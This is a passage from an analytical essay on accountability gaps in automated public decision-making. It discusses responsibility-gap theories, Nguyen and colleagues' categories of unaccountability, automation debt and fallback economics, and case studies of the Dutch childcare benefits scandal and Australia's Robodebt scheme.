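The gaps have different causes and so need different remedies. Software that explains its results might help the doctor, but it would not oblige a contractor to answer to parliament. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of contractors in American welfare programmes who could not or would not explain why their systems had failed. A law that makes manufacturers pay for every accident would compensate crash victims, but the manager might treat the payments as a business cost. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would rather design the whole arrangement of people and machines for "meaningful human control", so that it responds to human reasons and suits people's actual abilities, though they only sketch this proposal.

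They also argue that the culpability gap is older than learning machines. Bureaucracies and large companies have long caused harm for which no individual deserved much blame. AI adds new versions of the problem and makes it more visible.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the view of Simpson and Müller (2016), who accept the gap but do not find it troubling. A bridge sometimes collapses although everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts this as long as the risk was as low as technically feasible and was fairly distributed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes someone can say what reasonable care means for AI, which is the point in dispute. The answer surely varies from system to system. An engineer can easily say how a wage calculation should treat a corrected report, but not so easily how a car should behave in every kind of traffic.

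In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that technology has not created a responsibility gap. He therefore opposes both the pessimists who would halt the technology and the optimists who try to bridge the gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI causes a gap. By contrast, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* accepts that there are gaps and argues that we should sometimes welcome them.

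Part of the disagreement is about definitions. For Matthias, calling a person responsible can mean that she should explain her intentions when asked, or that she deserves reactions such as resentment, blame or gratitude. He also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a gap defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones.

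But there is also a real disagreement, and *Responsibility gaps and technology* argues that an important part of it is about how much those reactions matter. People who think responsibility means deserving blame will find that nobody is responsible for some accidents, while those who think it means owing an explanation will nearly always find a person or an organisation that owes one. A tribunal like Ms Adler's doesn't have to decide which view is right.

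Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that when no one can be blamed, people will take less care because they can always excuse themselves, and victims will find it harder to get compensation. This seems a good reason for organisations to face consequences for their failures even when no individual was at fault.

### Who gains when nobody answers?

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sinks" for arrangements, such as a dense bureaucracy or an opaque algorithm, in which nobody can identify a person who must answer for a decision. Suppose Ms Adler rings the benefits office. The clerk cannot change a score, his manager says that the company calculates the scores, and the company has no contract with her. All three may be polite and honest, but none of them does anything about the wage reports. Davies stresses that such arrangements also block feedback,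 so complaints like hers may never reach anyone who could change the specification.

Some researchers think organisations benefit from this. Nguyen and colleagues cite Vesa and Tienari (2022), who argue that organisations can treat unaccountability as a resource by presenting AI as objective and independent of human influence. Matthias has come closer to this view, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

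An organisation may benefit from confusion about who is responsible, even if it never intended that confusion. If claimants can't establish what went wrong, fewer of them will win their appeals, and the organisation will pay out less. It would be better evidence of intent than the benefit itself if the organisation had refused to use an easy way to clarify who was responsible, or had withheld documents it had ready.

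The evidence from Nguyen and colleagues only partly supports this. They found 27 passages in academic papers about people who excuse themselves by calling AI inevitable or too complex to govern, but only 4 in their interviews with people who work with AI. Commercial pressure came up almost as often in the interviews (20 passages) as in the papers (23). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the practitioners may not have noticed the excuses or may have taken them for granted, but perhaps the academics overestimate how often people make them.

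### Can an arrangement make accountability impossible?

Nguyen and colleagues claim that some arrangements leave no one to hold to account. They compare being accountable to being a company director, a position that exists only under an institution's rules, so expertise alone does not make someone a director. Similarly, they argue, an actor is accountable only if it can justify its conduct and bear consequences, and an institution recognises it in that role.

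To find out when this happens, they searched a research database for papers that mention AI or algorithms together with words such as "unaccountable". They found 472 results and, after further selection and following up citations, kept 15 papers. They then reanalysed 27 interviews from an earlier project, 13 with technical specialists, 7 with legal experts and 7 with people who study technology in its social setting. From this material they derived nine categories of unaccountability and 20 diagnostic questions. The table gives a simplified version of one question from each category and the number of passages they assigned to that category.

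| Category | One of its questions | Passages in papers | Passages in interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people and organisations | Is it clear which organisation must answer? | 69 | 55 |
| Nobody to sanction | Is the actor a legal person? | 19 | 21 |
| Gaps in the rules | Do the laws say clearly what accountability requires? | 18 | 58 |
| Opaque systems | Can anyone trace a bad outcome to a decision, a data source or a person? | 68 | 26 |
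| No moral capacity | Can the AI system understand consequences or learn from them? | 29 | 12 |
| Speed and change over time | Can human oversight keep up? | 21 | 19 |
| Displaced blame | Can the person formally responsible actually intervene? | 41 | 33 |
| Excuses about AI | Do people still expect accountability when others call the system too complex to govern? | 27 | 4 |
| Commercial pressure | Does accountability survive pressure to cut costs? | 23 | 20 |

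These figures measure how much material supports each category, not how common the conditions are. A search for "unaccountable" finds papers that describe failures. Nguyen and colleagues also chose their interviewees to represent particular perspectives, and one team member coded all the interviews, although the others regularly reviewed the codes. This is a reasonable way to compile a list of possible problems, but it can't establish that any of them is unsolvable.

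Their own discussion weakens the strong claim considerably. They place the conditions on a scale. At one end, an organisation can solve the problem with existing measures, such as clearly assigning responsibility to someone. They put most conditions in the middle, where a solution requires new rules or different incentives, and those who profit from the present arrangement may resist it. Accountability is conceptually impossible only at the far end, where the problem is that an AI system cannot suffer punishment or feel remorse.

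That last point is true, but it shows only that the machine cannot answer for the decision. One interviewee remarked that if a dog bites you, you sue the owner and not the dog. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a legislature can similarly make people liable for a system regardless of fault, or restrict its use, although they describe this as relocating or containing the problem. Their claim is still a useful warning to an organisation that thinks more training or a better manual will be enough, but it does not justify telling a claimant that nobody can answer her.

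For similar reasons, the 17 of 20 conditions that they found in the OpenClaw agent do not measure how far accountability had failed. At least three of the questions are about whether the software is a legal person, resembles a natural person or can understand consequences, and any ordinary spreadsheet would fail all three.

Other questions are much more useful. The benefits office could ask whether a specific person must answer for wrong refusals. It would find that nobody must, and it could appoint someone within a week. It could ask whether the official who confirms refusals can really intervene, and it would have to admit that he usually can't. It might also ask whether its staff and the company's analysts know the standards that apply to their work. Twenty passages in the interviews, but none in the 15 papers, were about practitioners who had no contact with such standards. Nguyen and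 colleagues point out that a new standard won't help people who have never heard of it.

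## How does automation narrow the options for correction?

Suppose the benefits office appoints Ms Brandt to answer for wrong refusals, and in June she discovers that the program counts refiled wages twice. She knows what went wrong and has the authority to act. But the program has been running since January, and some ways of correcting its decisions have become expensive or are no longer available.

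### What five months can do

The most obvious problem is the number of people affected. If the office decides 3,000 claims a month and the double counting causes a wrong refusal in one of every hundred, it has wrongly refused 150 people by the end of May. If officials had decided the claims, a colleague who decided a similar claim differently might have noticed the mistake, but automation removes that check. The refusals may even look like a success, because the office counts them as suspicious claims it stopped. Tran similarly warns that when institutions shut out people who know of failures, their record may look good only because the evidence never reached anyone who decides.

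Ms Brandt would like experienced caseworkers to recheck the 150 claims. But the office let most of them go when it bought the system, and those who stayed have not calculated anyone's income since. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), who work at the bank Santander's AI laboratory, propose that a company should score this kind of risk before it automates a job. One score, from 0 to 1, covers the loss of tacit knowledge, meaning judgement that people acquire through experience and cannot fully write down. They assume that this risk grows by 0.03 a year as software takes over routine cases. The figure is a default setting, not a measurement, and they try out the method on simplified job profiles.

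They also assume that a second risk, that the organisation cannot cope when the system fails, falls by 0.02 a year because AI becomes more reliable. This seems doubtful, because a more reliable system fails less often and so gives staff less practice at working without it.

The office could replace the system, but leaving a supplier takes a lot of work. According to Tran, an essential service that leaves a cloud provider may have to rewrite its applications for a different interface, move large amounts of data, replace the services that check users' identities, rebuild the models it has adapted and retrain its staff. Buying from a domestic company does not necessarily make this easier. Updates can also limit what the office can check. If the provider replaced the fraud model in March, Ms Brandt may be unable to rerun a January claim on the version that scored it, unless the contract requires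 the provider to keep old versions.

Meanwhile, other systems may have used the refusals. Perhaps the council gives a heating discount to everyone who receives housing benefit, and its computer reads the office's decisions every night. Paying Ms Adler the benefit would not restore the discounts she missed unless someone also corrected the council's records. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues include the number of dependent systems in their fragility score. In one of their examples, a loan-approval job with no manual fallback and three dependent systems scores 0.61. Their method protects the human role because of fragility only if the score is at least 0.70, so the missing fallback would not stop a bank from automating the job.

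The tax authority may have corrected its records since January, so that Ms Adler now has three wage reports instead of four. That would help her next claim, but Ms Brandt could no longer tell from the database whom the program had refused because of a duplicate. She would need a copy of the data from the day of each decision, and nobody kept one.

Finally, claimants have only a month to appeal, counted from the refusal rather than from the discovery of the error. By June, at least 120 of the 150 have lost their right to a hearing before they had any reason to ask for one. The law may allow the office to reopen their cases on its own initiative, but the claimants can no longer force it to.

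Managers may accept each of these losses separately without noticing how they add up. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call the accumulation "automation debt". They measure it as the share of a process that software performs, weighted by working time:

ρ = minutes in automated steps / minutes in all steps.

They recommend a warning when ρ reaches 0.80. If a claim takes 50 minutes of work and the official's confirmation takes 5 of them, ρ is 45/50, or 0.90. However, they waive the warning if regulation requires a human in one of the remaining steps. A law requiring the official to confirm each refusal would therefore remove the warning in Ms Adler's office, even though he sees only the scores and could not take over the calculation. Asking him to decide a few claims without the software would be safer.

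### Deciding before anyone knows

In January the analyst could have changed the specification in an afternoon, but he had no reason to. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time they recognise the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become expensive and slow. Collingridge concluded that we should prefer technologies whose mistakes we can discover and correct cheaply.

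The dilemma is less severe for errors that a test can reveal. Someone could have entered a refiled wage report in December and seen the wrong average. The dilemma is more severe for effects that appear only in use, such as claimants no longer applying because they fear a refusal.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, it can be valuable to remain able to act differently as new information arrives (Li, 2026, *Metis AI*). They called this quasi-option value.

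A hypothetical office can automate fully and dismiss its caseworkers, saving 10 units in the first year, or automate but keep enough caseworkers as a fallback, saving only 7. In the second year, it finds out whether the system is sound. If it is, the system is worth another 10 either way. If it is faulty, the office loses 40 without a fallback and nothing with one.

| | Year one | Year two if sound (probability 0.8) | Year two if faulty (probability 0.2) | Expected total |
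|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 10 | 10 | −40 | 10 |
| Fallback kept | 7 | 10 | 0 | 15 |

The expected totals are

10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 10 for full automation, and

7 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 15 with the fallback.

If the probability of a fault is q, keeping the caseworkers as a fallback is better by 40q − 3, so an office should keep them whenever q exceeds 7.5 per cent. An office that is 90 per cent sure of its system puts q at 10 per cent, so it should still keep them.

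The benefit depends on finding the fault. Suppose the office keeps its caseworkers but never learns whether the system is faulty, and so keeps running it. Its expected value for the second year is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, and its total is 7, which is worse than full automation. Being able to act on what it learns raises the total from 7 to 15, so the quasi-option value is 8.

More generally, if the office detects a fault in time with probability d, the fallback gives a total of 7 + 8d, which exceeds 10 only when d is above 37.5 per cent. An opaque system therefore reduces the value of a fallback, even one that works perfectly, because nobody knows when to use it. This is one way a broken accountability chain can leave fewer useful options for correction.

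Li argues that systems that maximise expected value tend to commit too early because they treat the decision as a single calculation. The example suggests that this depends on what the calculation includes. It also uses ordinary expected values, but the fallback comes out ahead because the calculation includes the second year and what the office will know by then. If the budget covered only the first year, full automation would come out ahead by 10 to 7.

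The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- It does not consider who bears the loss. If claimants bear 30 of the 40 and the office only 10, the office will find the fallback worthwhile only when q exceeds 30 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance of a fault, it will dismiss the caseworkers although this makes people worse off overall.
- It assumes that a fault shows itself after a year. If this took five years, the office would spend 15 on the fallback, at 3 a year, to avoid an expected loss of 8.
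- It assumes that the caseworkers remain as good as they were, and that a fallback prevents all harm. In reality some people will have lost their flats before anyone switches to it.
- It also needs a value for q, which Collingridge would say nobody has at the start. The office might be unable to tell whether the chance of a fault is 2 per cent or 20, and the right decision is different in each case.

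### The authority and the means

The example assumes that the office is free to use its fallback once it finds a fault. Tran's two hospitals show why this may not hold. One has a committee that can suspend the system but no safe way to run the service without it, so it is in the same position as the office that dismissed its caseworkers. The other could easily switch, but nobody there has to consider a complaint, so it may never use the fallback it paid for.

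Tran's review combines research on national control over technology with research on how organisations learn. It proposes five conditions that institutions must meet together in order to learn from experience and change course:

1. They recognise and retain relevant knowledge.
2. They pass it on to other institutions that need it.
3. They protect people who raise serious challenges.
4. They authorise someone to make corrections.
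5. They preserve a workable alternative or a way out.

In the benefits office, a clerk who spots two identical wage reports has to record them, and the note has to reach the company's analyst. The clerk must not suffer for reporting the problem, and Ms Brandt must have the power to order a change. The office also needs a way to pay people while the program is out of use. If any of these conditions isn't met, the double counting could continue.

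Tran's "authoritative corrigibility" also requires a reasoned response that others can review. An advisory panel whose findings never reach the people who control the contract does not provide one. An institution can keep a system after a complaint and still meet the requirement, as long as it documents its reasons and can revise the decision later. Canceling a system does not prove that the institution learned anything, since it may have just run out of money.

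These five conditions are sensible things to look for, but the review does not measure correction, so it does not establish that institutions that meet all five correct their mistakes sooner. Tran chose the 72 sources for their relevance to the argument and did not keep a full record of the search, so nobody can check what the selection missed. Tran acknowledges that nobody has tested whether each condition is necessary or whether one can make up for another.

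### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents receive childcare benefit as an advance, and the authorities later check how much they were entitled to. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to score applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found its use discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials did not learn why an application had received a high score.

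The model helped select parents for checks, but the law and the officials determined what happened to them. The tax authority treated the benefit as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid the last €500 of her childcare costs might have to repay all of it. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency, and refused instalment plans to parents whom they accused of intent or gross negligence. Ranchordas (2024), in *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, compares the scandal with Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government also pursued people who had never intended to commit fraud. She also describes how governments closed the counters where people used to get help in person.

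Software was therefore only one cause, and the groups that officials investigated because of a childminding agency would have been in trouble even without a risk model. Parents had a right of appeal, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law, so a parent could appeal in time, prove that she had made only a small mistake and still lose. A right of appeal can be useless if the court applies the same wrong rule as the office that made the decision.

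Some government lawyers warned early about the injustice to parents. One of them was Sandra Palmen, now the state secretary responsible for the compensation, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. In Tran's terms, the institution had the knowledge but did not connect it to a decision that would change practice. The warning did not depend on understanding the risk model, so better software documentation would probably not have been enough.

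The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026) reports that the government had stopped intensive checks on benefits in 2020 and began to reintroduce them in stages only in 2025. The government cannot say how much money it loses to fraud and error. Stopping a harmful system is much easier than replacing it with a fair one, and the government apparently had no replacement ready.

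Correcting the individual cases has taken even longer. Parents could apply for compensation until the end of 2023, and about 69,000 people did. By February 2026 the authorities had assessed all of them and recognised more than 43,000 as victims. Each victim receives at least €30,000, and about 7,400 parents had objections pending, according to the government announcement *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (Rijksoverheid, 2026).

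Welingelichte Kringen's *Alle aanmeldingen gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal beoordeeld* gives an average payment of €40,400 and a reserve of €11.7 billion for the whole operation. At that average, 43,000 payments would total about €1.7 billion. Most of the rest is presumably for further damage, debts, support and administration.

Parents who lost more than this covers, such as a home or a job, can claim additional compensation. About 19,000 had claimed it by March 2026, and 3,300 had received it, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). About 9,000 were waiting for a committee on actual losses, which would have needed another 15 years to help them all, at about 50 cases a month. The government asked these parents to choose a quicker route with standard amounts instead.

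One of the quicker routes, run by a foundation, is also too slow to meet the government's target of the end of 2027. According to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, the foundation completes about 300 claims a month and needs to complete at least 675. In October 2026 Palmen still hoped to meet the target, and told NPO Radio 1 that the operation should stay within its budget, which was approaching €12 billion and not yet fully spent. Support from local councils will continue until at least 2030. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) reports that the cabinet also sent parliament a bill in October 2026 to clarify which steps and time limits apply to councils and parents.

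The compensation may also contain large-scale errors. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC cited seven sources close to the assessments who said the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) relays the findings, including that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings and that real victims waited longer as a result.

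If the number is right, it is nearly half of everyone recognised, and at €30,000 each the mistakes cost at least €600 million. The ministry did not expressly deny the findings but said nobody can draw a sound conclusion without reassessing every file. It does not plan to reassess them or ask for the money back. After what happened to these parents, demanding repayment from them again would be hard to justify, so this error probably cannot be corrected either.

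NPO Radio 1 reports that the finance ministry had a data vault with sensitive documents and personal data that it had not shared with the parliamentary inquiry. An independent investigation is under way. Palmen says the authorities use the official systems to assess who is a victim, but wants them to inform parents if the vault turns out to contain something relevant.

The harm also reached people who had never applied for the benefit. In November 2026 a court in The Hague published a judgment that holds the state liable for damage to the children of an affected parent. Three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), have put questions to the government about it in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. Correcting the benefit decision when it was made would have meant recalculating one parent's entitlement, but years later a court has to work out how the decision affected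 a child growing up.

All this is strong evidence that late correction is expensive and inaccurate, but much weaker evidence that automation caused the delay, since officials and judges had the power to soften the rule and did not use it for years. Bovens and Zouridis recommended hardship clauses for such cases. Ranchordas is more cautious about individual treatment, because too many exceptions conflict with consistency and the rule of law. But a rule that reclaimed only €500 for a €500 mistake would have helped most of these parents without any exceptions.

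### When software is easier to correct

Automation can also make correction much easier. Once Ms Brandt has found the double counting, the provider can change one instruction, and every claim from the next morning on will use the right average. If two hundred officials had misread the rule, the office would have to retrain them all, and some would go back to their old habits.

Software can also make past errors easier to find. If the office kept the original data, it could rerun all 15,000 decisions from January to May overnight and identify the 150 wrong ones. If people had made the decisions, somebody would have to reread the files, which might not include the reasons. But if the office didn't save the data, automation can make it nearly impossible to find the people affected.

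A quick correction can be wrong, and a wrong one affects every claimant at once. The provider may also be unwilling to change a product that it sells to twenty other offices. Even if the system is corrected and rerun, nobody gets paid unless the office has the authority to reopen old decisions.

Fallbacks also cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong. Tran accepts that spare staff, compatible interfaces and practice runs can reduce efficiency, and that an institution cannot remove every dependency. The old way of working may also not have been good, as the petty decisions on Dutch student grants showed.

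But instead of keeping a full second workforce, an office could have a few caseworkers decide 100 randomly chosen claims a month by hand, without seeing the program's results, and then compare the two sets of decisions. If one claim in a hundred is wrong because of refiled wages, the chance of the sample including at least one such claim is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) in the first month and 87 per cent after two months. The caseworkers would stay in practice, and Ms Brandt would probably have known about the double counting by the end of February, when it had affected 60 people rather than 150.

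## Why did repeated warnings fail to stop Australia's Robodebt?

Australia's Department of Human Services had warnings about Robodebt, a scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, before the scheme started. In 2014 the department compared debts calculated by the proposed method with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and the two amounts differed in just over 95 per cent of cases. Government lawyers advised in the same year that the method might not be lawful. The department used it anyway, from 2015 until November 2019.

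Most of what we know about why the warnings failed comes from a royal commission, a public inquiry that Catherine Holmes led from August 2022 to July 2023. The *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) covers her findings chapter by chapter.

### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose Mr Cole earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. He correctly reports that he earned nothing while on the benefit. The tax office's record shows only that he earned $26,000 that year. The program divides this by 26 and attributes $1,000 to every fortnight, so he appears to have hidden $1,000 each time he claimed. If a fortnightly income of $1,000 rules out any benefit, the department will demand that he repay all 13 payments, a total of $7,800, even though he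 owes nothing.

The error doesn't cancel out over the year. In the fortnights when Mr Cole worked, the average is $1,000 too low, but he received no benefit then, so there is nothing to correct in his favour.

Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Before Robodebt, the department seldom used it, and when it did, it usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been regular. The law based benefits on the income of each fortnight and allowed averaging only in specific circumstances.

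According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department invited recipients to provide evidence that they had not under-reported their income, and demanded the money if they failed to do so. An agency that claims a debt would normally have to prove it, but here recipients had to disprove it. They might need payslips from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, and their old employers might have closed. If they moved house and never saw the letter, their silence counted against them. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60 per cent did not respond, far more than the department had assumed.

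Officials defended averaging as a "last resort" that they used only when the recipient provided nothing better. But many different patterns of work can add up to $26,000 a year. If Mr Cole has lost his payslips, dividing that total by 26 still gives the department no evidence of what he earned in a particular fortnight.

### How many people?

The published figures differ because they count different things. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) cites a Royal Commission exhibit that lists 220,439 reviews before 2017, 681,292 in the programme that began in early 2017, and 247,459 in another that began in October 2018. Of these reviews, about 1.15 million in total, four in five came after the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had, in Holmes's view, become apparent.

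Not every review ended in a debt. Mortgage Business reports that $1.73 billion in unlawful debts was raised against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) quotes minister Bill Shorten's figure of 433,000 victims and reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. These figures are consistent if the larger group received demands and the smaller group paid at least part of them.

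The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives the government's figure of "more than 500,000 victims", which is harder to reconcile. It may count debts rather than people, or include people who were reviewed but owed nothing.

Accounts also differ on when the scheme ended. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income, but it did not cancel existing debts until 2020.

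### The missed chances

Two departments were involved. Human Services made the payments and ran the scheme, while Social Services was responsible for the policy and the legislation.

| When | Warning | Who knew | Who could act | Why averaging continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services lawyers doubt that averaged debts comply with the law | Officials in Social Services | Heads of both departments | Human Services kept developing the proposal |
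| January to March 2015 | Social Services says the scheme needs a change in the law | Senior officials in both departments | The minister and cabinet | Officials removed averaging from the wording |
| Mid-2015 | Most people in the pilot do not respond | Managers in Human Services | Head of Human Services | A written briefing on the pilot never went to her |
| 2016 to January 2017 | Compliance officer Colleen Taylor reports that staff cannot check debts properly | Her managers, later the head of the department | Head of Human Services | She did not engage with Taylor's concerns |
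| January 2017 | The acting head of Human Services requests legal advice | The department's lawyers and executives | Head of Human Services | On her return she stopped the work, the Royal Commission found |
| January to April 2017 | The Ombudsman investigates | Officials in both departments | Ministers, on the Ombudsman's findings | Officials misled the Ombudsman |
| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging is insufficient evidence | Appeals staff and lawyers in Human Services | The department's executives | They neither appealed nor changed the method |
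| By June 2017 | The consultancy PwC drafts a critical report | Head of Human Services | Head of Human Services | She decided not to take delivery, the Royal Commission found |
| July 2017 | The barrister Peter Hanks challenges the scheme's legality at a conference | Chief lawyer and head of Human Services | The same two people | Neither sought outside advice |
| February to April 2018 | An earlier ruling by Terry Carney, a former tribunal member, reaches the new head of Human Services, and he publishes an article against the scheme | Chief lawyer and new head of Human Services | The new head | The chief lawyer assured her that it was lawful |
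| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz sends Social Services draft advice on averaging | Lawyers and managers in Social Services | Head of Social Services | The advice arrived as a draft, and averaging ran for 15 more months |
| September to November 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that aspects of averaging are unlawful, and a case is before the Federal Court | The government | The government | It stopped raising debts solely from averages |

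In the first two years, the warnings stayed inside the departments. The government wanted savings from welfare, and officials felt they had to "just get it done". When Social Services objected to averaging in January 2015, Human Services removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from the brief but kept the method. On 25 March, cabinet's budget committee approved a proposal stating that the way income was assessed would not change.

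The minister, Scott Morrison, had signed an earlier brief that mentioned the need for new legislation. The Royal Commission found that he allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the later proposal contradicted that brief. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) later found that he had not acted corruptly. It attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Morrison's *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) goes further, claiming that the NACC cleared him of misleading cabinet.

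By January 2017 newspapers were full of complaints about averaging, so nobody in charge could have been unaware of it. Christian Porter, the minister for social services, knew that the scheme used averaging but never asked his department for its legal advice. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, also knew, but he left the method in place because he believed that he was bound by cabinet's decision. In 2015, however, officials had left averaging out of the proposal that cabinet approved. The head of the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) complained to Tudge about averaging and the reversed burden of proof. He fixed some of the practical problems on her list but did not change either of those.

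Human Services had the authority and the means to stop averaging. Between February and August 2017 it suspended the practice for people who had received a first letter but had not completed their review. It also renamed the programme and required an employee to complete a manual step before it calculated a debt by averaging. This step did not make the calculation lawful, because the figure still came from dividing a year's income by 26.

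By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families named the scheme as a factor. The department looked into individual deaths but did not review the scheme's method. Stopping the scheme would have meant giving up savings the government had already promised and admitting that earlier debts were wrong. The savings never reached the promised level, partly because the online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to answer questions.

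### How officials misled the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates government agencies and can publish the results. Its investigation in early 2017 was one of the best chances to end the scheme, because the Ombudsman's staff asked whether averaging was legal and Social Services had the answer in its files.

Officials from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. They then obtained new advice from one of the lawyers who had worked on the earlier advice. The new advice supported averaging as a last resort, and the Royal Commission found that pressure from a colleague had influenced it. On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked about the legal basis for averaging. A draft reply four days later included both pieces of advice, but the department sent only the new one.

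This might have worked, but Human Services separately handed over the brief that Morrison signed in 2015, which mentioned a change in the law. The Ombudsman's office asked about it the next day. Social Services then provided the 2014 advice as well and said that Human Services had since adjusted the scheme to meet its concerns, although Human Services had made no such adjustment. The department withheld the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the advice was about the same scheme that was now operating.

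The head of Social Services then signed a letter assuring the Ombudsman that the scheme was lawful. He did not know about the 2014 advice and had not asked whether any advice existed. The Ombudsman gave the letter substantial weight and printed it as an appendix to the April 2017 report. Both departments later cited that report to defend the scheme. An oversight body that depends on an agency for information can end up strengthening the agency's position. The investigation would have been more useful if the Ombudsman had obtained independent legal advice.

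### Why the rulings corrected only single cases

Anyone with a Robodebt could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review it, and some people won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous rulings against averaging at the tribunal's first tier. On 8 March 2017 the tribunal held that averaging did not provide enough evidence for a debt. The same reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging, but the ruling set aside only one decision.

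Human Services did not appeal the tribunal's ruling. Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the department's appeals branch, accepted before the Royal Commission that not appealing amounted to admitting the tribunal was right. Yet The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that she had never read the ruling. Her branch included it in a list of cases for Annette Musolino, the department's chief lawyer, and noted that there were no grounds for an appeal. Musolino accepted that she had not set up a system to monitor the legal issues such rulings raised.

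An appeal would have brought the question before a higher body. The department avoided that risk by accepting the ruling and cancelling one debt. Suppose 1,000 people each have a wrong debt of $2,000, and 20 of them go to the tribunal and win. The department gives up $40,000 and can still collect $1.96 million from the other 980.

Other recipients also had little chance of learning about the victories. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier social security decisions that involve significant legal conclusions, and that both departments set up systems to bring such decisions to senior officials' attention. Publication would have let Mr Cole quote the ruling in his own appeal, but he would still have needed to appeal. To correct the system, someone in the department had to treat the ruling as a reason to stop. But when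 the new head asked about Carney's ruling in March 2018, Musolino told her that there had been no error.

### How far was opacity to blame?

The method was simple enough to check with a pocket calculator. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of an "extremely rigid" system of business rules, so there was no statistical model that needed an expert to interpret it. In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, Holmes calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

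Lack of expertise played only a small part. Two of the officials who developed the idea misread a section of the Social Security Act and thought it allowed them to average people's income. But the lawyers at Social Services understood the section, and Human Services received their objection before cabinet saw the proposal.

The warnings failed partly because of secrecy. Cabinet did not know that the proposal relied on income averaging, the Ombudsman did not know that the explanation from Social Services was false, and the departments kept no minutes of some of their earliest discussions. But secrecy does not explain why averaging continued for almost three years after the press had described it. In that period, the people with the power to stop the scheme had publicly defended it, and several of them avoided asking for advice they might not like.

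The case is therefore weak evidence that automation breaks the chain of accountability. Two departments had overlapping responsibilities, which can easily create an accountability sink, but the Royal Commission could still work out who had known what and when. This took 115 witnesses, more than 958,000 documents and a budget of about $30 million, according to the Tasmanian Times and *Robodebt Royal Commission*, an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The Commission relied mainly on emails and other office documents because the witnesses' direct evidence was so poor.

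Software made the harm larger. The department could not have reviewed more than a million cases as cheaply by the old method, in which staff looked for evidence of each person's income. However, the scheme's manual process had already brought a dramatic increase in income averaging during the first year, before the online system started in July 2016.

Robodebt is not much evidence of how hard it is to find an error in a complex model, because its error was obvious. It does suggest that explaining the model would not have been enough to stop the scheme. If officials can ignore a mistake this simple, they could surely ignore one that takes a statistician to explain, and they could more easily justify doing so.

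### What happened afterwards

In 2020 the government settled a class action, cancelled all debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging, and promised to repay the money. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June.

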